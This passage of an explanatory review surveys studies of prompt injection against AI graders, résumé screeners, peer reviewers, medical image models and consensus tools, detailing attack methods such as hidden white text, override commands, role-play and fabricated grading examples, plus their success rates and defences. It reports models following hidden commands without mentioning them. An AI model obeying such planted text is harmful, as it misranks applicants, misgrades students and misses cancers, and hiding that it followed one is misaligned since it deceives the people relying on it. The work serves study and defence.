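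Every rise in match rating also counts equally toward the success rates. If an employer interviews both potential and strong matches, only a rise from no match changes who gets an interview. Ordinary variation between runs may account for part of the lowest rates.

Success rates in real hiring could be higher or lower than in the test. The researchers inserted their text with web-page formatting code, which the models could read. Text extracted from a PDF normally includes the hidden words without that code, so a model in a real workflow would have fewer signs that anything was hidden. But a workflow that first sorts a résumé into fixed fields might discard a command. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. The paper's defences lowered the success rates but also caused more honest candidates to be rejected.

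Neil Gong, a co-author of the hireEZ study, told Kingery that these attacks "would have been completely effective" a few years ago. This suggests that they work less well now, but the evidence in the table is mixed. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was more vulnerable to all four kinds of attack than the older GPT-4o mini.

### When the model also writes the recommendation

Many recruiters read a model's explanation of its choice as well as the label it assigns. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) examined how hidden text in a CV affects that explanation. Wirth invented three CVs for a data scientist job in Mannheim, Germany. The best candidate had a doctorate in computational linguistics. The worst had a business degree with a mediocre grade and had worked only as a supermarket cashier. Wirth hid white text in the cashier's CV and gave all three CVs to two versions of the model Qwen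 3 30B, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without.

Without hidden text, both versions of the model, one with reasoning and one without, recommended the candidate with the doctorate. When hidden text told the model to choose the cashier and portray the others negatively, both versions recommended him. The version without reasoning credited him with Python experience that his CV didn't mention, which a recruiter could have caught by comparing the recommendation with the CV. The version with reasoning used true facts to argue that he was the best cultural fit because he was a native German speaker, and that the strongest candidate's research was too narrow. A recruiter who checked those facts against the CVs would have found no errors.

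In the last experiment, the hidden text gave specific, deliberately absurd arguments, such as presenting the poor grade as a strength. Both versions still argued for the cashier. The version without reasoning left out the argument about the grade. The reasoning version included it but used a phrase that revealed it was following instructions to reframe his weaknesses.

This is a very small study, with one attacker, one model family and six published outputs. Wirth calls it qualitative and says that the errors may not appear every time. It shows that a model can write a persuasive case for an unqualified person, but not how often this happens. It also complicates the finding that reasoning makes attacks less likely to succeed, because the attacks that do succeed may be harder for a human reader to notice.

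### Results outside the laboratory

The evidence from real applications is anecdotal. The Star describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé, then six from about 30 after she added hidden instructions, and eventually a job. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise from under 2% to 20%. But reporters looking for people who use the trick are more likely to hear from those for whom it worked, and she sent the two batches at different times. A London consultant in the same article got five interviews within days of adding hidden text, but at least one recruiter discovered it and rejected him. A third applicant didn't get the job after a recruiter turned all the text black and found what he had hidden.

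The number of résumés that benefit from hidden text depends heavily on the model. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 résumés and 1% of them contain hidden text, mostly keywords. If hidden keywords succeed about 10% of the time, which is typical of the models in the table, around ten of those 100 résumés would rise by a level. With GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, more than 80 would. These estimates are rough and assume that real hidden text works as well as the laboratory version, and some of the résumés that rise would still fall short of the cut-off. If the same 100 applicants switched to false notices about the requirements, between 33 and nearly all of their résumés would rise, depending on the model.

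## Manipulated student work in automated grading

Grading is easier to study than hiring because a rubric defines what earns marks, the result is a number, and researchers can grade the same answer many times to see how much its score changes. Even so, two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Researchers at the Wharton School reported in April that hidden commands had little effect on the strongest models, but researchers at Michigan State University reported in June that attacks on automated graders succeeded more than half the time.

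### Simple commands

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 grading trials on 144 papers. Half were student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and half were much longer professional research papers. Each model gave a paper 0 to 2 marks on each of five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, for a total out of 10. The researchers anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for them to rise.

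Every model graded each student paper unchanged and in six manipulated versions, ten times per version. Each manipulated version had a command to award full marks, written as either one sentence or a long paragraph, at the beginning, middle or end. The long paragraph also claimed to override all earlier instructions and told the model not to mention the command.

The commands raised the scores given by three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) by about 2.6 percentage points on average, or a quarter of a mark out of 10. Scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 percentage points, or almost two marks. The paragraph had more than twice the effect of the single sentence on the frontier models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

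Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the stronger models. Placing the paragraph at the beginning or middle of a long professional paper raised the scores Gemini gave by more than 10 percentage points. Placing it at the end had no effect, although that position worked best on GPT-4o mini.

The frontier models mentioned the commands in only 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. The models mentioned the single sentence more often (2.3%) than the paragraph (0.6%), perhaps because the paragraph included an instruction not to mention it. Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores barely changed, mentioned a command in only 0.1% of trials, so a teacher reading its comments would almost never learn that a student had tried to cheat. Wanjura and colleagues suggest having another LLM review the grading transcripts, but they tested no defences. They also warn that more sophisticated attacks could be more effective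 than the simple ones they used.

Simple commands have worked much better in other tests. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that one strongly worded command added an average of 6.43 marks on a 27-point scale, about 24% of the range. Gains were between 2 and 16 marks. The grading prompt had no protection against injection.

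In 2025, Milani and colleagues tested six public chatbots on 32 exam answers from a business course, in about 500 runs. They used white text to request either a pass or a grade in the top quarter of the scale, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer reached the requested level. Every attack succeeded when the chatbots graded answers one at a time. Requests for a pass added 1.4 to 2.3 marks out of 12, depending on the chatbot, and requests for a top grade added 3.8 to 5.6.

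When the teacher uploaded the whole class's answers together, requests for a top grade succeeded between 9% and 63% of the time. Scores rose by 0.4 to 2.0 marks, less than when answers were graded separately, although Milani and colleagues conclude that shared sessions amplify the bias. The chatbots' explanations also matched the grades less often in shared sessions. Even without an attack, the six chatbots graded batches more generously, and four of them failed nobody, so the two ways of grading started from different scores. This study tested no defences either.

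### Fabricated grading examples

*Important You should give me full credits!*, by Li, Filippov and colleagues at Michigan State (2026), used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Each question was worth three or four marks. The graders were GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

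The study assumes a student who submits once, sees only a score and may not know the questions in advance. The same attack text therefore had to work on any question. Li and colleagues produced it in three ways:

- They wrote commands by hand. Some claimed that the rubric or the correct answer had changed, and one gave the grader the role of a lenient teacher.
- They had another LLM write a text, see how far it raised scores on practice questions, and keep trying to improve it.
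- They put 32 fabricated grading examples before the student's answer. Each example gave full marks to an answer regardless of its quality.

Many grading systems show the model a few marked answers so that it grades consistently. The fabricated examples imitate these answers and contain no command.

Attempts to manipulate the grader raised the score 56.9% of the time, averaged over graders, questions and attacks. Fabricated examples worked best overall. Hand-written and machine-refined texts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than 10% of the time on every set of questions, but the model was vulnerable to fabricated examples.

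The machine-refined text was weaker and less consistent than the hand-written commands. Li and colleagues think the attacking model had little to learn from because it received only a score, with no explanation of why an attempt failed. If they are right, a school that returns only marks gives attackers less help than one that also returns the grader's reasoning, but honest students lose that feedback too.

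### Warnings and guard models

Li and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. The first added warnings to the grading prompt. One warning, placed before the student's answer, told the model to treat everything between two markers as untrusted. Another listed common tricks to ignore, and a third restated at the end that only the official rubric counted. A fourth combined all three. The second defence was a guard model called PIGuard, which checked each answer before it reached the grader. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still raised the score.

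| Grader | Hand-written, warnings | Hand-written, guard | Machine-refined, warnings | Machine-refined, guard | Fabricated examples, warnings | Fabricated examples, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.0 | 6.3 | 40.7 | 3.4 | 72.8 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3 | 22.2 | 18.2 | 17.3 | 56.3 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 40.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 4.1 | 25.6 | 6.1 | 84.4 | 16.9 |
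| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9 | 7.0 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 72.7 | 18.2 |

Warnings changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1% of the scale. But with warnings, every grader except Claude still averaged above 30% across the three attacks.

A warning may work better when it comes before the student's answer. Li and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in Qwen3 4B. The warning before the answer reduced attention to an injected command by 54.5%, while the two warnings after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%. This evidence comes from one small model, and attention is only a rough guide to what determines a score.

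PIGuard did better than the warnings in every row. It caught 94% of the answers with hand-written commands, 88% of those with machine-refined text and 78% of those with fabricated examples. A second guard, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the hand-written commands but only 7% of the machine-refined texts and 3% of the fabricated examples. Li and colleagues point out that developers typically train guard models on explicit commands, which the fabricated examples don't contain. PIGuard caught about 96% of the fabricated examples in chemistry answers but only about half of those in general science answers.

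PIGuard's precision was above 98% in tests where between a third and a half of the answers contained an attack. Its figures for hand-written commands imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, so if only 1% of answers contained an attack, its precision would be roughly 70%.

The guard columns in the table assume that every flagged answer gets the score it would have had without the attack. To restore that score, a school would have to remove the injected text or ask a teacher to mark the answer, and both take time.

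Li and colleagues also tried checking the graders' explanations, because successfully attacked graders often mentioned following updated instructions. Wanjura and colleagues' graders did not mention the command, but the two findings are compatible. Their frontier models had mostly ignored the command, and a model that ignores a command is less likely to mention it.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

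The two studies largely agree on simple commands. Both found that a Claude model resisted them and that at least one small model was easy to fool. The Wharton average comes from the most expensive models of the time, while Li and colleagues tested cheaper versions from the same companies and two models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. A school that marks thousands of short answers may well choose a cheaper model, so the less reassuring results may be more relevant to it.

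Li and colleagues also used stronger attacks, including fabricated examples, the only attack that worked well on Claude. The Wharton study tested nothing similar. Even among plain commands, wording can matter a great deal. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) varied the wording, position and repetition of text hidden in research papers, and wording made the most difference. The documents also differed in length. An injected paragraph is a small part of a research paper, but 32 fabricated examples can be many times longer than a short exam answer.

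Finally, the headline numbers measure different things. Wanjura and colleagues report the average change in score, while Li and colleagues report a success rate that counts any increase in score. An attack that added 0.1 marks to every student's score on a 10-mark scale would raise the average by 1% of the scale but have a 100% success rate.

### How chance can count as success

If an attack counts as successful whenever the mark rises, its success rate will include rises the attack didn't cause. Suppose a model grades the same answer many times and gives it 1 mark out of 3 in 20% of gradings, 2 marks in 60% and 3 marks in 20%. If a researcher grades the answer once, adds text that has no effect, and grades it again, the second mark will be higher than the first 28% of the time.

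The first score is 1 and the second is higher in 20% × 80% = 16% of cases. The first is 2 and the second is 3 in another 60% × 20% = 12%. The useless text therefore "succeeds" 28% of the time. The score also falls in 28% of cases and stays the same in the other 44%. In general, if t is the probability that two gradings of the same answer tie, the rate of false success is

b = (1 − t) / 2.

Averaging several gradings before comparing them can make this worse. If the researcher compares the mean of five gradings with the mean of five others, the differences shrink, but exact ties also become rarer. In this example, ties drop from 44% to about 20%, so the useless text now appears to succeed about 40% of the time. On a scale with very fine steps, the rate of false success approaches 50%.

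Li and colleagues graded each answer five times and reported averages, which reduces random variation but does not eliminate it. With warnings in the prompt, machine-refined text succeeded 20.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, even though the average score fell by 4.6% of the scale. Random variation could explain this result, as could an attack that raised some scores but lowered others by more. In either case, a student would have little reason to use the attack.

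The correction is to grade the unchanged answers a second time, in exactly the same way, and report how many of those scores rise. A stricter control adds harmless text of the same length in the same place, since extra text may move a score whatever it contains. If the observed success rate is s and the control rate is b, a rough estimate of the share of answers the attack really moved is

p = (s − b) / (1 − b).

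This calculation assumes that the attack always raises the score when it works, and that the other scores vary only by chance. With the observed rate of 56.9% and a hypothetical control rate of 28%, p, the share of answers on which the attack works, is about 40%. The study gives no control rate, so this estimate only illustrates how large the correction could be.

Chance cannot explain all of the study's results, because random rises and falls tend to cancel out in an average, and the average changes were often large. Even with warnings in place, hand-written commands raised Llama's scores by 55% of the scale. The Wharton study also uses an average, which reduces the effect of chance in the same way. However, an average rise of 2.6 percentage points could come from small gains on every paper or large gains on a few, and a school would want to know which.

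*GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure of success, the share of responses that contain the grade the attacker wanted. This can include cases where the model would have given that grade without the attack. The study tested seven open models on marking answers right or wrong, and most of the answers were written by other LLMs. Role-play instructions succeeded 38% to 49% of the time on average, depending on the set of questions. Computer-optimised strings of characters succeeded 15% to 28% of the time, but they are harder to notice because they disturbed the grader's overall accuracy less.

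The role-play results may overstate what a student could do. In a comparison on Chinese university entrance questions, the instruction succeeded 49% of the time when placed at the end of the whole grading prompt, but between 15% and 30% of the time when placed right before or after the student's answer, where a student can write. The study tested no defences.

### Why broken code can receive high marks

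Programming assignments have more places to put text that doesn't affect the work. A compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, ignores comments and the meaning of variable names. An LLM reads both as ordinary language. A student can therefore put a message to the grader in a comment, a variable name, or code that never runs, and the program will behave the same.

In *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 17 kinds of attack. They collected 25,000 student submissions in C, C++, Java and Python, but calculated their results from samples of 650 for the larger models and 2,500 for the smaller ones. Each model marked the code out of 100, mostly for correctness. Human experts checked 500 of the marks for unmanipulated code and largely agreed with them (correlation 0.92).

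The study uses three measures. The first is the share of submissions whose score rises by more than 15 marks, a threshold meant to filter out random variation. The second is the average change in score. The third, a severity index, is also based on the change in score, but it triples the change when a failing submission passes, with a pass mark of 50 and a maximum of 100 per submission. Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the three measures with four invented submissions:

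| Submission | Score before | Score after | Rise of more than 15? | Change | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 | No | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 90 | Yes | 60 | 100 |
| C | 45 | 65 | Yes | 20 | 60 |
| D | 20 | 20 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | | | 50% | 22.5 | 42.5 |

Submission C gains twice as many marks as A but counts six times as much, because a false pass is given triple weight for certifying a skill the student lacks. The factor of three is a choice, and a higher one might be reasonable for a medical school than for an introductory course.

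The most effective attack was role-play, which assigned the grader a new role, such as a professor known for generous marks. The next table gives the share of submissions whose scores rose by more than 15 marks under this attack, the average share across all attacks, and the severity index for role-play.

| Model | Role play (%) | Average of all attacks (%) | Severity, role play |
|---|---|---|---|
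| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 39.4 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 43.5 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.0 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6 | 60.0 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7 | 38.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | not given separately | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 32.4 | 24.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.5 | 25.4 | 0.6 |

The rates above 95% that the paper emphasises are for the strongest attack, and a typical attack was much less effective. Still, Sahoo and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 frequently gave full marks to code that doesn't compile.

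The bottom two rows look odd. By the study's formula, if 29.5% of GPT-5 mini's scores rose by more than 15 marks, those rises alone should add at least 4.4 to the severity index. The index is 0.6, which is possible only if other scores fell considerably. Either GPT-5 mini gave some manipulated code lower marks, or its marks often changed by more than 15 for reasons unrelated to the attack. In the second case, the threshold did not filter out the noise, and 29.5% overstates the attack's effect.

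Sahoo and colleagues argue that developers have trained models so heavily to follow instructions that they also follow the student's, and that more capable models are therefore worse graders. The first claim fits the success of role play, but the table gives little support to the second. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the smallest models and did worst, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B did nearly best. Sahoo and colleagues suggest in one place that GPT-5 mini fails to understand complicated attacks and in another that its training made it cautious, but they test neither explanation.

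GPT-5 was more vulnerable when grading C++ (91.0%) than Python (62.1%). The researchers think the long comments and headers common in C++ give an attacker more room. That is plausible, but the C++ and Python submissions may also have differed in other ways.

*How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, also found that role play was the most effective attack, with an average success rate of about 88% across six models. It used the same four sources of student code, so it adds little independent confirmation. It also shows that attacks can backfire. False evidence of quality, such as a claim that the code had passed every test, lowered the scores Llama 3.2 gave by about 24 marks on average.

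Neither code study tested a defence or ran the submitted programs as part of grading. Many courses already run submissions against automated tests, and comparing those results with the model's grades would expose many false passes. Essays have no equivalent test, so a school that doubts an essay's mark needs a teacher to read it.

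## Peer review, medicine and public consultation

A conference may rely on LLMs without knowing it, because a reviewer can upload a manuscript to a chatbot and submit the reply as a review. A survey by the journal Nature, cited in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, found that more than half of researchers use AI tools during peer review, often against the rules. Some conferences use AI reviewers openly, and *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) gives the artificial intelligence conference AAAI as an example. In both cases, authors have a reason to write for the model as well as for the human reviewer.

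### Hidden prompts in research papers

In July 2025, instructions to AI reviewers were discovered in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 17 papers with them, and Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18. The manuscripts' authors had hidden the instructions with methods such as white text. Lin sorts the instructions into four types, ranging from a plain command to write a positive review to a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

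One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules, since it affects only reviewers who hand the paper to an LLM. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests.

Lin has the better argument. A trap has to make the review contain something a human reviewer would be unlikely to write, and praise doesn't meet that test. Some commentators call hiding a request for praise self-defence, which is a little more persuasive, because authors have a real grievance when a reviewer never read their paper. But the request doesn't produce a fair review, and it puts honest authors at a disadvantage.

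Publishers' rules on AI in peer review differ. According to Lin, Elsevier prohibits it entirely, while Springer Nature permits limited use if reviewers disclose it. The machine learning conference ICLR classed hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct in its 2026 policy.

### How much hidden text changes a review

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed three versions of every paper: the original, one with added text that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and one with added text that criticised it and asked for low scores. The table shows the percentage of ratings that favoured acceptance, including "borderline accept". Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 43% of their ratings. The last column shows how often a model gave a rating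 that isn't on the conference's scale.

| Model | Unchanged | Praise added | Criticism added | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 94 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 | 56 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 | 7 |
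| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 | 56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 | 60 |

Several models favoured every paper when praise was added. But most of them favoured nearly every paper without it, although their instructions said that the conference accepts fewer than 25%. Keuper's abstract says that many models favoured more than 95% of papers without manipulation, but the table shows only two above that level and two more at 94%.

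Because the models already accepted so many papers, the effect of praise understates how easily they were swayed. Praise could raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate by only 6 percentage points, while criticism lowered it by 94. The three models that barely reacted to either text also gave invalid ratings more than half the time, so they may have been poor at following any instructions, including the reviewer's.

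Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found a much smaller effect. They had GPT-5 mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, another machine learning conference. On a ten-point scale, human reviewers gave an average score of 5.70 and the model gave 6.86. A hidden command to ignore earlier instructions and write a positive review raised the model's average by 0.35 points, to 7.21.

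More specific commands had a larger effect. GPT-5 mini never gave an unchanged paper a 10, but it gave that score in 30% of cases when the paper contained a hidden instruction to do so. It also followed a hidden instruction to mention only one weakness in 30% of cases. The older GPT-4o mini followed the score instruction 57% of the time and the weakness instruction 81% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also found that if the 2023 conference had relied on the model's scores, with a threshold based on the human ratings of accepted papers, 479 of 500 rejected papers would have qualified. A conference using such a lenient reviewer would have to raise the threshold or rank the papers, and a hidden request for a perfect score would then help an author much more.

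The May 2026 benchmark *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested 12 models on 898 papers. The researchers altered a font so that a human saw harmless words, such as a copyright notice, while software extracted a command to write only a positive review. Three Gemini models raised the scores of 73% to 79% of the papers they had originally scored below 8, depending on the model and conference. GPT-5.4 did so for only 7% to 13%.

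Newer models were not consistently safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most recent model in the benchmark, was among the most vulnerable, while GPT-5 mini, about nine months older, mostly resisted the attacks. As in the grading studies, chance may explain some of the lowest rates, especially because papers picked for a low first score tend to score higher when scored again.

The same problem affects the study's conclusion that hidden text can soften a review without changing the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its score for only about a tenth of the papers but listed fewer weaknesses in about 40% of reviews. A softer review would matter to an editor who reads the comments, but the number of weaknesses listed could also vary between any two reviews of the same paper.

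### Why the peer-review results differ

GPT-5 mini appears in all three experiments, so differences between models can't explain the whole spread.

| | Keuper | Zhu and colleagues | *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Praise and a request for high scores | Command to be positive | Command to be positive |
| Position | Directly before the paper | Inside the PDF | At the start of the PDF |
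| Result for GPT-5 mini | Favourable ratings rose from 54% to 100% | Average score rose by 0.35 points | 10% to 20% of papers scored below 8 got a higher score |

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured success. On the ICLR scale, a paper that moves from 5 to 6 goes from "borderline reject" to "borderline accept". If the 46% of papers that GPT-5 mini had rated unfavourably all moved up by that one point, Keuper's acceptance rate would reach 100% with an average gain of only 0.46 points. The real average gain may have been larger, but the first two results could be closer than they look.

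A command's effect also depends on its wording and position. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* compared five commands. One that asked for a perfect score raised the score of every paper that had started below 8, while one that only asked the model to leave out negative points raised 37%. The same command raised 91% of scores when placed at the end of the paper and 58% when placed in the middle. Repeating it up to nine times brought no consistent benefit, and Zhu and colleagues found the same with GPT-5 mini.

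Keuper put the added text at the start of the user's message, before the paper, where a model could easily mistake it for the reviewer's own request. In the other two studies, the added text was inside the document, where a real author would have to put it.

The reviewer's instructions, which an author can't know in advance, can also shift scores more than the attack did. When Zhu and colleagues told the model to be critical and gave it a reference paper for each score, half of the unmanipulated ICLR papers got an 8. That share rose to 66% without the reference papers, and fell to 7% when they told the model to act as the harshest member of the committee.

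These attacks work only if the hidden text reaches the model. In Keuper's tests, ChatGPT read white and tiny text in an uploaded PDF, but Google's Gemini web service did not. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the researchers hid text at the end of the conclusion, but one review system usually cut papers off before that point, so they had to insert the text into the system's input themselves.

All these attacks used fixed wording, and a more patient author could make the hidden text more effective by testing and revising it. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, describe an experiment on 100 papers in which researchers repeatedly refined the text against a substitute reviewer. Within a few rounds, the text pushed ratings close to the maximum.

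### How ICML used hidden text to catch reviewers

The machine learning conference ICML used the same weakness to enforce its own rules in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two policies. One banned any use of LLMs in reviewing, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was acceptable.

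The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They added hidden instructions to the PDF for an LLM to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer writing without an LLM would almost certainly not use both, because the chance of picking any given pair is below one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared, a person read the review to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instructions.

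The check found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, whose own submissions depended on their conduct as reviewers. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also penalised any co-authors who had broken no rule. ICML deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used LLMs for more than half of their reviews. The first version of the post wrongly linked all 506 reviewers to the rejected papers, and the organisers corrected it in March.

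They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at one in 10,000. This is a far stronger guarantee than detectors of manipulated résumés or essays can offer. But the figure covers only flags that arise by coincidence, and the organisers cannot tell from it how much a flagged reviewer relied on the LLM.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could easily get around the check, especially as it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. It mainly catches people who upload the PDF to a language model and copy the reply, so the 1% figure is a minimum.

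In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. GPT-5.4, however, resisted commands for a positive review. Agarwal and colleagues don't name the models they tested, but the two results together suggest that a model can refuse to inflate a score and still obey hidden text that asks for something harmless. An employer or school shouldn't assume that a model ignores hidden text just because it ignored a crude request for top marks.

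ICML's method is also an example of an honest trap. Its phrases identify the LLM without asking for a better or worse verdict, and the organisers checked for them afterwards. Some authors defended their hidden commands as a test, but those commands did not identify the LLM in this neutral way, and no check followed.

### Objections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS repeated the idea in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports several objections from reviewers.

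Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argues that a trap that assumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. The trap could also harm honest authors. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible, and he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had put the text there. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper, but other reviewers may not find out in time that the organisers added it. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it replies to reviewers who notice the text and tells them not to penalise the paper.

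Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that won't fix the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says the approach is feasible and that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from chatbots.

Atito also found the same hidden prompt in all four papers she reviewed. This raises a statistical concern that neither side mentions, because ICML's low error rate depends on choosing unusual pairs of phrases at random for each paper. The phrases that The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS include "The claims of the paper", which many human reviewers might write. If NeurIPS relied on a few common phrases, ICML's error rate would not apply to its check. The committee declined to give details because they would make the check less effective.

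### Cancer images and surgical video

In medicine, the patient usually wants an accurate answer, so the likely attacker is someone else. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, suggest criminals, blackmailers, insiders and political actors, who could alter an image before it reaches the hospital or on its way to the company that runs the model.

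The study tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, the researchers told the models to report a healthy organ, placing the instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer.

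| Model | Missed without attack (%) | Missed with attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

Text that was tiny or barely darker than its background worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, switching to low-contrast text reduced the miss rate from 69% to 14%. This was lower than the 35% miss rate with no attack, which shows how much the results can vary with only 18 cases.

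Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to answer ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer. Neither measure, nor the two combined, protected Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The ethical instruction reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Every image contained a cancer, so the study could not test whether hidden text also makes models report disease in healthy patients. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), tested attacks in both directions. It used 100 short video clips and eight tasks, such as finding polyps and spotting a sponge left in the patient.

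The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 80% of the questions correctly without an attack. Its accuracy fell to 45% when misleading text appeared in the prompt and to 50% when it appeared throughout the video. The other three models' accuracy fell from 65–74% to 16–26%. Misleading text shown briefly at the beginning or end of a clip reduced accuracy less.

In a separate test on bleeding, false text made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. Qwen 2.5-VL correctly recognised 70% of the clips without bleeding before the attack and 3% after it. The test used ten clips of each kind, so the exact rates are uncertain.

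The researchers then asked the models to judge the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before answering. These intermediate judgements also became less accurate under attack. A surgeon who read the model's reasoning could therefore find an explanation that supports the wrong answer, as could a recruiter in Wirth's study of hidden text in CVs. Step-by-step reasoning improved Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67%, but reduced that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 50% to 37%.

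Neither medical study tested documents written by patients. A patient who fills in a symptom form to get a prescription or an earlier appointment may have as much to gain from manipulating the model as a job applicant does, and doesn't need access to the hospital's network to do it.

### Consensus statements in public consultation

Researchers are also testing LLMs that read many people's opinions on a policy and write a consensus statement. Here too, anyone who contributes text can try to influence the result. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025), by Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues, examines this risk. A later version is a chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis.

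The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom to simulate attacks that amplify one viewpoint, suppress others or steer the consensus elsewhere. The attacks' success depended on how opinion was divided and on the rhetorical style of the injected text.

Manipulation is harder to define in a public consultation than in hiring, because everyone who takes part is supposed to influence the outcome and forceful argument is legitimate. A reasonable rule would let participants try to persuade other people but not instruct the model on how to treat their opinions. But the rhetorical styles in the experiment suggest that some attacks could look much like ordinary argument.

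Gudiño-Rosero combined three defences: a detector for injected text, a step that converts opinions into a structured form, and further training that rewards the model for resisting attacks. The 2025 paper reports attack success rates near zero across political parties and policy areas, but only for consensus statements that took a clear position. This excludes vague statements, which might also suit an attacker. If most participants support a policy, an opponent gains something when the statement is too vague to show it.

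### Benefits, courts, loans and insurance

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* comes closest to a test of decisions about public benefits. It studied assistants that process documents for local governments, and it rated attacks by the administrative harm they could cause. How well defences worked depended on the attacker's aim. The study suggests that the defences failed to stop falsified summaries because they did not track where information came from. An official who reads only the summary could not tell that a claim came from the applicant.

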